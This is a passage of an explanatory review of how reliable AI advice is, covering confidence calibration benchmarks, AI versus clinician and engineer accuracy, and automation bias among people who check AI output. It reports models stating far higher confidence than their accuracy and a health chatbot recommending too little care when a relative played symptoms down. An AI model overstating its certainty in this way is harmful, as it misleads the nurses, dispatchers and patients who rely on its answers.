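Researchers often use the Brier score, which rewards both accuracy and honest confidence. For each answer they take the difference between the confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), square it, and average over all answers. Lower is better. In the example the score is

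0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

With a stated confidence of 70% it would be 0.21.

Even perfect calibration doesn't show which answers are wrong. If 100 answers all have 70% confidence, a nurse knows that about 30 are wrong but not which ones to look up. To tell them apart, she needs the wrong answers to have lower confidence than the right ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well confidence separates the two on realistic factual questions. The probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one is typically between 0.70 and 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing. By the paper's calculation, a user who wants to cut a 25% error rate to 5% by discarding doubtful answers would also have to discard more than half of the right ones.

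### How well current models do

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and requested a percentage with each answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

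| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing at 25% confidence | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. Flash-Lite was one of the newest Google models in the test, so a hospital can't assume that a recent model is well calibrated, particularly if it chose a small, cheap one. Claude Opus 4.6, however, was underconfident on all four kinds of question. At least when someone asks for their confidence as a number, language models aren't always overconfident, contrary to the common claim.

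*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was much more overconfident than Anthropic's Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's average stated confidence was about 98%, but only about 82% of its answers were right. In the part of the audit with buried evidence, it gave 118 of its 123 scored answers a confidence of 90% or more, and about 22 of those were wrong. A rule that sent only low-confidence answers to a person would have caught almost none of these errors. Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the cleaner part of the audit and mildly overconfident on the part with buried evidence.

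Results in mathematics are similarly mixed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared models' confidence with their accuracy in filling gaps in proofs. The average difference was 12 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and larger for the other models. At the highest confidence level, where a user is most likely to stop checking, the difference was under 1 point for GPT-5.2 and 5 points for Opus 4.5, but still 12 for Gemini 3.1.

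The largest gap between estimated and actual success comes from problems that no human had solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated as at least 50% likely to be within its reach. Its average estimate was 62%, and it settled about 10%. Settling that many is remarkable mathematics. The gap is also larger than it would be on problems somebody else had picked, because the list favors problems the model overrated. But a manager who asks an AI system which tasks it can handle introduces the same kind of selection.

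A centre could correct for a steady bias. If it found that answers marked 98% certain were right 82% of the time on its own questions, the screen could show 82%. The centre would need to recheck the figure after every model update, and it still wouldn't show which answers were wrong.

### What readers make of the wording

Most people never see an AI's confidence stated as a percentage and have to infer it from the prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested 301 people recruited online on how well they do this. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with probabilities they extracted from the models.

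With the models' ordinary explanations, participants generally overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers and were poor at spotting errors. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the model's own probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about errors that was missing from the explanations.

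In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Long explanations made participants more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A three-paragraph reply about a drug dose may therefore be more persuasive than a single line without being any safer to follow.

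Expressed doubt strongly affected participants' trust. They trusted answers that began "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. To simulate an honest system, the researchers then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the probability the model gave its answer. In that subset, participants' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at spotting errors.

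However, participants' own answers didn't improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they could change the model's answer, but they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they did change it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of those same cases. They lacked the expertise to use the warning. A warning of uncertainty can help a nurse who has two minutes to check a formulary (the hospital's list of drugs and doses), but it probably helps much less when a call-taker has nowhere else to look.

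The participants were lay people and the models are old. The researchers also chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and the overestimates might be smaller in everyday use. These limits are weaker reasons to doubt the effect of length, because it appeared in the pooled results for all three models.

### What "low risk" leaves out

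Advice can also sound more certain than it is when software turns risk scores into categories. Suppose a hospital labels patients "low" if their risk of collapsing overnight is below 5%. A patient at 0.2% and a patient at 4.8% get the same label, although the second patient's risk is 24 times as high. Of 1,000 patients at 4.8%, about 48 will collapse despite being labeled "low".

The percentage behind the label is an estimate. Suppose the hospital checks 200 past patients in the "low" group and finds that 2 collapsed. The observed rate is 1%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%. If 20 of the 200 were over 90 and none of them collapsed, the rate for that age group could still be as high as 14%, yet the screen shows the same "low" label for a 92-year-old as for everyone else in the group.

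Categories such as "low" are useful because a nurse with thirty patients can't weigh thirty probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues note that verbal phrases communicate uncertainty simply and effectively, despite their lack of precision. A hospital can keep the category to guide action and show the evidence next to it, for example "low: 2 of 200 similar patients collapsed; few of the 200 were over 90". This adds one line to the screen and gives the nurse a reason to look again at a patient over 90.

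### Are people any better?

Some may object that doctors and dispatchers are overconfident too, so AI is not unusual in sounding surer than it should. In *ConfidenceBench*, one human volunteer answered the same 200 questions as the models, with internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105, nearly level with the two best models and far better than the worst. This result supports the objection for the best models and weakens any general claim that people judge their own certainty better than AI does, though it comes from a single person who wasn't answering as an expert.

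Steyvers and colleagues also tested people and models on the same questions, but their participants judged the model's answers instead of their own. The models' internal probabilities were clearly a better guide to whether those answers were correct than the participants' judgments were. Neither study compares an experienced dispatcher's confidence with a model's on a real call. How often each is wrong is also a separate question from how sure each sounds.

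People can learn to correct for the overconfidence of someone they know well. Colleagues who work with a doctor for years learn that her "definitely" means about 80%, and she learns it herself when her patients come back. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that people learn the value of admitting doubt outside school, from the consequences of being wrong. Correcting for a language model's overconfidence is harder, because it may say "definitely" both about a common drug and about one it has hardly any data on, and a vendor can replace it overnight with a version whose "definitely" means something else. But software can record a percentage with every answer for later comparison with outcomes, which few dispatchers would tolerate for their own judgements. A dispatch centre willing to make that comparison could end up knowing more about the model's overconfidence than about its staff's.

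## How AI errors compare with human errors

Doctors, dispatchers and engineers make mistakes too, and whether AI makes more of them depends heavily on the task. Language models have done better than doctors at diagnosing difficult written cases. But several recent models did worse at rating the danger of car faults than a rule simple enough to apply by hand.

### How reliable experts are

Experts disagree more than most patients would guess. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore et al., 2015) compared 115 US pathologists' diagnoses of breast tissue slides with those of a panel of three specialists. The pathologists matched the panel 75% of the time. They agreed with it on 96% of invasive cancers but only 48% of slides with atypia, abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer.

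How often experts disagree sets a minimum on how often they are wrong, even when nobody knows the right answer. If two doctors disagree on 20% of yes-or-no cases, exactly one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 10%. The true rate may be much higher, because they can also agree on a wrong answer.

An expert can also judge the same case differently on different occasions. In *Noise* (2016), Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues report that when pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their two ratings was only 0.61, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

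*Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage* (Sax et al., 2023) provides a human baseline for triage. It compared the urgency level that nurses gave on arrival with what later happened in 5.3 million visits to hospitals in northern California. The level was too low in about 3% of visits and too high in 29%. The 3% is low partly because most patients weren't seriously ill. Nurses gave a suitably urgent level to only 66% of those who were.

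### Simple rules against clinicians

Psychologists were comparing human judgement with formulas long before language models existed. Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Each tested a clinician's predictions, such as whether a patient would recover, against those of a statistical rule that combined a few facts the same way every time. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinician or better.

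*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) compared clinicians' predictions with those made by mechanical rules in 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the counting method, rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, with the rest roughly level. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had also interviewed the patient, which many of them would regard as their main advantage.

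Consistency seems to be a large part of the explanation. Lewis Goldberg tested this in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) with 29 clinicians who had judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula that imitated their judgements. Most of the formulas diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same reasoning the same way every time.

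Meehl also described the main exception. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but you know he broke his leg this morning, you would be right to ignore the formula. A dispatcher who hears a caller gasping has this kind of knowledge, and no rule can list every such fact in advance. But people think they've found such an exception far more often than they have, which is one reason clinicians who are allowed to overrule a formula are often less accurate than the formula alone.

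These findings support risk scores much more than chatbots. Meehl's rules were based on the recorded outcomes of similar patients and gave the same answer to the same facts. A language model is trained mostly on text, and its answer may change when a nurse rephrases the question. Even a risk score loses its advantage if the patients differ from those it was developed on or if it mostly repeats what doctors already suspect, as the Epic sepsis results showed.

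### Early results in hazard analysis

Engineers do a hazard analysis before a car or a chemical plant goes into use, listing the ways it could cause harm. An omission can be worse than a wrong entry, because nobody designs a safeguard against a hazard that isn't on the list.

For *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), Diemert and Weber asked an early version of ChatGPT 78 questions about a water heater. They used STPA (Systems Theoretic Process Analysis), in which analysts model a system as controllers issuing commands and work out what follows if a command comes too early, too late or not at all. They graded every word of the replies, and found something correct and useful in 64% of replies and something incorrect in 59%. When they made the heater more complicated by adding valves and a heat exchanger, the share of incorrect words rose from 11% to 36%.

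No engineer answered the same 78 questions, so the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT did worse than a person would have. The researchers also noticed that reading the model's reasoning, even when it was wrong, often led them to insights of their own, a benefit their grades didn't capture.

Other early tests found a mixture of good ideas and errors. Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, had ChatGPT 3.5 analyse six consumer products, including window blinds and fire extinguishers, and asked product safety professionals to judge the results. ChatGPT was better at brainstorming ways a product could fail than at the rest of the job, and its guidance was too generic and occasionally outlandish. In another test, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 listed in an STPA (Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas,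 2024, summarised in Siddique's *The Competence Shadow*, 2026). Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when the models worked without human help.

AI output can closely resemble expert work and still be mostly wrong. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o and a version of Gemini, on a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which engineers go through a plant part by part and ask what would happen if, say, the flow or pressure were too high. The models worked from a diagram of pipes and instruments. Their worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet,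 so even if 37% of them made sense, an engineer would have had to throw out more than 20.

The safeguards these models generated were mostly procedures, such as instructions to staff. Safety engineers normally prefer to remove a hazard by design or put a physical barrier in front of it, and use warnings and training only when neither is possible. A long list of procedures may therefore leave a plant less safe than a shorter list that includes a relief valve.

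Some results are more favourable. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a language model generated 50 scenarios in which a system could cause a loss. Of these, 22 involved hazards that didn't follow from the system diagram the model was given, and reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful. The researchers call their case study preliminary. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues compared ChatGPT's analyses of an emergency braking system and an electricity network with experts' published analyses. They found ChatGPT inadequate by itself, but concluded that experts who worked closely with it might do better than experts alone.

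### Newer models and car safety

The largest recent test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is much harder to dismiss as out of date. It gave nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, cases from real car safety projects. In every case the car produces unintended drive force, but the road, weather, speeds and people nearby differ. Certified engineers had already rated each case in workshops.

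Under the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, an engineer rates how badly people could be hurt (severity), how often the situation arises (exposure) and whether the driver or others could avoid the harm (controllability). A lookup table turns the three ratings into a safety class from A to D, with D the strictest. If the danger is low enough, the label is QM ("quality management") and the part needs no special safety measures.

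The models were nearly perfect at naming who was at risk but poor at describing the chain of events that leads to the accident. Their best score on the second task was 0.20 out of 1, because they tended to omit details such as a downhill road or the distance to the car in front. Another language model did this grading, though its grades agreed closely with certified engineers' grades on a sample of 180 outputs.

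Wu and colleagues scored the ratings with macro-F1. For each category, this measure combines the share of its cases that the model found with the share of the model's uses of that label that were right. It then averages the category scores, so rare categories count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1. The researchers also wrote a rule that uses only a few facts, for example rating severity at the maximum if the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist. They compared this rule with nine models, each tested under two kinds of instructions, for a total of 18 setups.

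| | Simple rule | Best language model | Setups the rule beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 of 18 |
| Safety class | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 of 18 |

The best model always beat the rule, but a company that picked a model without testing it would more likely than not have done worse than the rule on severity and controllability. This is a little like Meehl's finding that simple statistical rules often predicted as well as or better than clinicians, with the language model in the clinician's place.

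Engineers seem far more reliable than the models. When two of them independently reviewed each case for the benchmark, they agreed in about 90% of cases. That figure somewhat overstates their reliability, because they were checking ratings that colleagues had already made, and it is easier to agree when an answer is already given. It is also a plain percentage, so it can't be compared with a macro-F1 score. Still, no model exceeded 53% accuracy on the safety class. The test covers one kind of malfunction, and models may do better on faults that more people have written about.

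Siddique argues that hazard analysis has no answer key, which is a deeper problem for all of these scores. An unexpected arm movement by a robot is minor in a supervised factory cell but grave in the home of a person with dementia, and nobody can prove before an accident that a list of hazards is complete. If a model names a hazard that the experts left out, a test that compares its answer with their list may count a good idea as an error. This is a strong objection to grading brainstorming by similarity, but a weaker one to *SAFARI*'s ratings, because the engineers had a fixed scale and largely agreed.

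### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for personal health questions. The next month, news outlets reported that it missed emergencies. The reports were based on *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026), published in Nature Medicine.

The researchers wrote 60 case descriptions and gave the chatbot 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and sex or whether a relative played the symptoms down. Doctors had already decided the right level of care for each case. In emergencies, 52% of the chatbot's answers recommended too little care. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or whose breathing was close to failing to see a doctor within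 a day or two. It also recommended too much care in many mild cases. In borderline cases, a relative's reassurance made it much more likely to change its recommendation, usually towards less care.

OpenAI replied that it welcomed independent research and keeps updating the model, but that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product. That objection has some force, because a person describing chest pain can answer follow-up questions, and good triage depends on them. But plenty of frightened people will send one message and act on the reply. Updates could fix these particular cases, though a user has no way to tell whether they did.

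The 52% should also be read with caution because the test used sixteen versions of each case. The figure therefore rests on a small number of distinct emergencies, and two or three badly handled conditions could account for most of it. No clinicians took the same test. Comparing the 52% with the nurses' record in California, where about a third of seriously ill patients got too low a level, would be unfair to the chatbot because the researchers designed their cases to put it under stress. Nor is it fair to assume that the nurses would have missed the same patients, since someone whose breathing is close to failure is usually easy to recognise in person.

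### Where AI did better than clinicians

In other studies that gave AI and doctors the same cases, AI often did better. *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults in the Emergency Department* (Williams et al., 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could tell from the notes of two emergency patients which one was more urgent. On 500 pairs that a doctor also judged, GPT-4 was right 88% of the time and the doctor 86%, which is effectively a tie. The study counted an answer as right if it matched the urgency levels the hospital had assigned on arrival, so it measured agreement with ordinary triage, including its mistakes.

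*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced doctors, using the records of real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and the doctors received the same information, and other doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing who had made them. When the record held only what staff knew on the patient's arrival, o1 named the right diagnosis or something very close to it about two thirds of the time, and the doctors did so about half the time. The gap narrowed as test results came in. The result is impressive because emergency doctors most need help with early diagnosis from scant information, and the cases weren't picked for being unusual.

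The widest gap appears in a Microsoft study. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into exercises in which the solver asks questions and orders tests one at a time. Microsoft's system, which runs a language model through several roles such as proposing diagnoses and challenging them, solved 80% of the cases, and about 85% in a more expensive setting. The 21 doctors who tried a subset averaged 20%. But the doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or the internet, and the journal had published these cases because they were hard. A family doctor who looked things up would presumably have done better, and few of her patients have diseases this hard to diagnose.

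| Task | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more urgent of two patients | 88% | 86% |
| Diagnosis from records at arrival | about two thirds | about half |
| Diagnosis of difficult published cases | 80–85% | 20% |

All three tests used written material. A triage nurse also sees the patient's colour and hears her breathing, but somebody had already put those observations into words before the AI saw the case. A model may also put the right diagnosis first and still give bad advice about how long the patient can wait, and the ChatGPT Health results suggest that advice about urgency should be tested separately. Still, o1 was already an old model by 2026, and a hospital that refuses all such advice because chatbots make mistakes is probably turning down some correct diagnoses that its doctors would miss.

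### Repeated and scattered errors

An AI tool that is wrong as often as a hospital's doctors may still be more dangerous than they are, because a single model can repeat the same error at every site that uses it.

Take an unusual form of heart attack that 200 hospitals each see five times a year, which makes 1,000 patients. Say that doctors miss 10% of them, each doctor for her own reasons. The yearly total will be about 100 misses and will almost always fall between 80 and 120. Now replace the doctors with a model that has a 10% chance of not recognising this form at all and otherwise catches every case. The expected number of misses is again

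0.10 × 1,000 = 100

but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. Across 50 such unusual conditions, the doctors would miss about a tenth of the patients with each, whereas the model would miss everybody with about five of them. A patient whom one doctor sends home may meet a more alert one the next day, while the model is likely to give her the same answer at every hospital in the country.

AI and human errors are both partly correlated. A model's answers vary with the wording of the question and with chance, while human mistakes cluster because doctors attend similar medical schools and read the same textbooks. Doctors nearly everywhere are prone to missing spinal abscesses, infections that can paralyse a patient. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker et al., 2022) estimated that emergency departments initially misdiagnose 56% of these abscesses, compared with 1.5%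 of heart attacks.

Repeated errors can also be easier to correct. If someone discovers that a model misses one form of heart attack, the developer can test a correction on thousands of recorded cases and send it to all 200 hospitals, which is far quicker than retraining every doctor. But someone has to follow up enough patients to notice the pattern, and the correction may introduce a new error at all of the hospitals.

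AI can also make mistakes in cases that people find easy. In Diemert and Weber's study, ChatGPT wrote that the valve letting water into a heater doesn't affect the temperature of the water coming out, an error that people could correct from everyday experience. In *SAFARI*, one model put a case in the strictest safety class on the grounds that the driver could do almost nothing, although the car was already slowing from 40 km/h and the pedestrian was 33 metres away. Even at 40 km/h, the car would take about three seconds to reach the pedestrian, and the engineers considered the situation easy to control. That error would add cost rather than cause injury, but the same weakness can also lead a model to underrate a danger. A supervisor who checks only the cases she finds difficult will miss these errors.

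### What an average says about lethal cases

*SAFARI* gives an example of accuracy rising while advice becomes more dangerous. Wu and colleagues ran each model twice, once with three solved examples and once with the same examples plus an instruction to write out its reasoning before answering. Written reasoning raised accuracy on the safety class for at least six of the nine models. Qwen3.5-122B went from 24% to the 53% mentioned above.

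Over all nine models, however, the share of hazardous cases labeled QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. In class C, the most dangerous in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. These cases are misses, since QM means that nobody has to add a safety measure. QM was a common label in the data, so a model that uses it more freely gets more of the harmless cases right, and these can outnumber the dangerous ones it now gets wrong. This is probably why a manager who compared the two sets of instructions by accuracy would often have chosen the worse one.

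Averages over patients can mislead in the same way, as with the imaginary dispatch tool that scored 99% without ever raising an alert. Doctors' averages also hide the conditions they miss most often, such as spinal abscesses, and a tool that is slightly worse overall could still save lives if it caught those. To compare staff with AI, a hospital therefore needs both to judge the same cases, with separate results for each condition that kills quickly.

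For a rare condition such as a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, no single hospital will have enough cases to show that an AI is reliable, even if it makes no errors on them. Vendors could collect enough cases cheaply by pooling old patient records from many hospitals.

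## Why people who check AI advice miss its errors

Organisations usually respond to worries about AI errors by having a person check the advice before anyone acts on it. This works only if the person notices when the advice is wrong. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, warns that people aren't always effective or consistent reviewers of AI output. This is usually because checking takes attention, and busy people have a reason to direct theirs elsewhere when a tool is nearly always right.

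### Wrong advice and missing alerts

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of experiments on this problem in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Researchers had studied complacency (monitoring an automatic system too little) separately from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap, because in both cases people shift their attention from the raw information to other tasks or the system's output. They found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent them.

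Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, and an omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning. In the imaginary dispatch centre, a call-taker makes a commission error by sending a crew after the caller has explained that the alarm is a test, and an omission error by filing a call as routine despite hearing the caller gasping. Omission errors are harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

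Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick produced both kinds of error in the laboratory in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students flew a simple simulated aircraft, keeping it on course while watching a set of gauges. Some also had a computer aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention and gave instructions for what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

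The aid failed to announce a few events. Students who had it noticed about 59% of these events, while students without it noticed 97%. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The correct information was in plain view throughout.

Professional pilots made similar errors in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues. Some remembered seeing instrument readings that confirmed a false warning, although the simulator had shown none. A nurse or dispatcher who tells an investigator that she checked the evidence may therefore be honestly mistaken.

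### How a good tool teaches people to look less

Suppose a tool is wrong once in 200 cases and a proper check takes three minutes. A nurse then does ten hours of checking for every error, and on most days she finds nothing. If the developer cuts the error rate to 1 in 2,000, she has to do 100 hours of checking per error. With each check that finds nothing, she learns to expect that the next one will probably be a waste of time.

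A more accurate tool can lose most of its benefit if people catch a smaller share of its errors. If a tool errs in 5% of cases and people catch 80% of the errors, 1% of cases end up wrong. If its replacement errs in 1% of cases but people catch only 20% of the errors, 0.8% still end up wrong.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran an early test of how people monitor automation in 1993. Forty people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. For some, the system's reliability stayed high or stayed low, and for others it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing its failures. Constant reliability therefore seems to make people less watchful, even when the system isn't especially good. But people noticed the failures very well when watching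 the system was their only task, which suggests that competing work causes much of the problem.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch has to divide her time between them, and she will miss some failures even if she divides it as well as possible. This seems right, and it makes whoever sets her workload partly responsible. A manager who gives a nurse thirty patients and two minutes for each has already decided that she will miss some of the tool's errors.

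The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less.

People also defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. A radiologist can check a circle drawn on an X-ray by looking inside it, but a doctor checking a written diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning that the AI was supposed to save her.

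### An imaginary AI for mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment on automation bias. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system, which didn't exist. For each mammogram, they chose a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggested category was right for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the suggestions, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

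| Share of mammograms rated correctly | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced readers got only two or three of the 12 mammograms right, and the very experienced readers got five or six. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was, which can lead to a needless biopsy.

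The pretend AI was right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. By a rough calculation from the table, the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% and the very experienced ones on about 71%. A hospital that paid very experienced radiologists to check this AI would have ended up with about the same accuracy as the AI alone.

The table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestion. Part of the gap between the columns exists because right suggestions helped them, so the harm from wrong ones is probably smaller than a fall from 79.7% to 19.8% implies. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that a system in clinical use would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that no patient depended on the answers. Radiologists may take less care when nothing is at stake, which could make the harm look larger than it would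 be in practice. But they also have more chances to become suspicious of a tool that is wrong 30% of the time than of one that is wrong 1% of the time, which could make it look smaller.

People may follow bad advice from a colleague just as readily. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors were given the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. So some of what researchers call automation bias seems to be a general habit of trusting advice when the answer is uncertain. But software can give this advice on every case, rather than a few times a day as a colleague does.

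### What readers do when the AI marks nothing

The experiment on mammogram categories mostly tested commission errors. An eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service tested omission errors. Each reader interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that, of the cancers the AI had failed to mark, the typical reader detected 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

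AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the AI had not marked them. This supports Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation unusually directly, because the researchers recorded where readers looked instead of inferring it from their answers. However, the study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many more AI errors than a screening clinic would see.

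Doctors make commission errors with real patients too. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. The clinicians still caught most of the errors, which is better than the radiologists did with the imaginary AI.

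### Trained doctors and planted errors

Language models might make automation bias worse, since they write fluently and their answers are hard to check. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

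The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other half saw ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. Assessors graded each doctor's reasoning without knowing which group the doctor was in.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

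After statistical adjustment, the difference in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. If these averages cover all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the loss on the three with faulty advice was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

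The course didn't fully protect the doctors from errors in the AI advice. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell whether the course helped or by how much. The researchers also wrote the errors themselves, and a model's own mistakes might be easier or harder to spot. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors did somewhat better when the screen showed an accuracy rating beside each recommendation.

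### How far advice moves an estimate

Doctors often have to estimate a quantity, and they can then move their estimate part of the way toward the advice. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked without AI, then judged the images again after a two-week break with an AI's estimates. In both rounds, they judged half of the images under time pressure.

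The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but it also produced automation bias at a rate of about 7%. The researchers counted a case as automation bias when an expert's first answer was right and the expert then switched to a wrong one after incorrect AI advice. Time pressure didn't raise the rate, but it made the errors larger. Earlier medical studies that counted errors the same way found rates of 6% to 11%.

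The 7% and the worse-looking results for the imaginary mammogram AI measure different things. Rosbach and colleagues knew what each expert had thought before seeing the advice, so they could leave out cases the expert would have got wrong anyway. They also used a real AI that made its own errors. The mammogram experiment counted every wrong answer on 12 cases where the researchers had deliberately given wrong advice.

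To study partial influence, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight she gave the advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. In a related analysis of their data, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did. They describe this as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen.

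Giving the AI this much weight can be reasonable. If two estimates are about equally good and their errors are independent, the best policy is to average them, which gives each a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards outside advice, which is too little by that standard. The harm comes from giving the AI the same weight when it is far off. If the true figure is 40% and the AI's estimate is 80%, a pathologist who first estimated 40% ends up at 60% by averaging, although averaging would have helped her on most other images.

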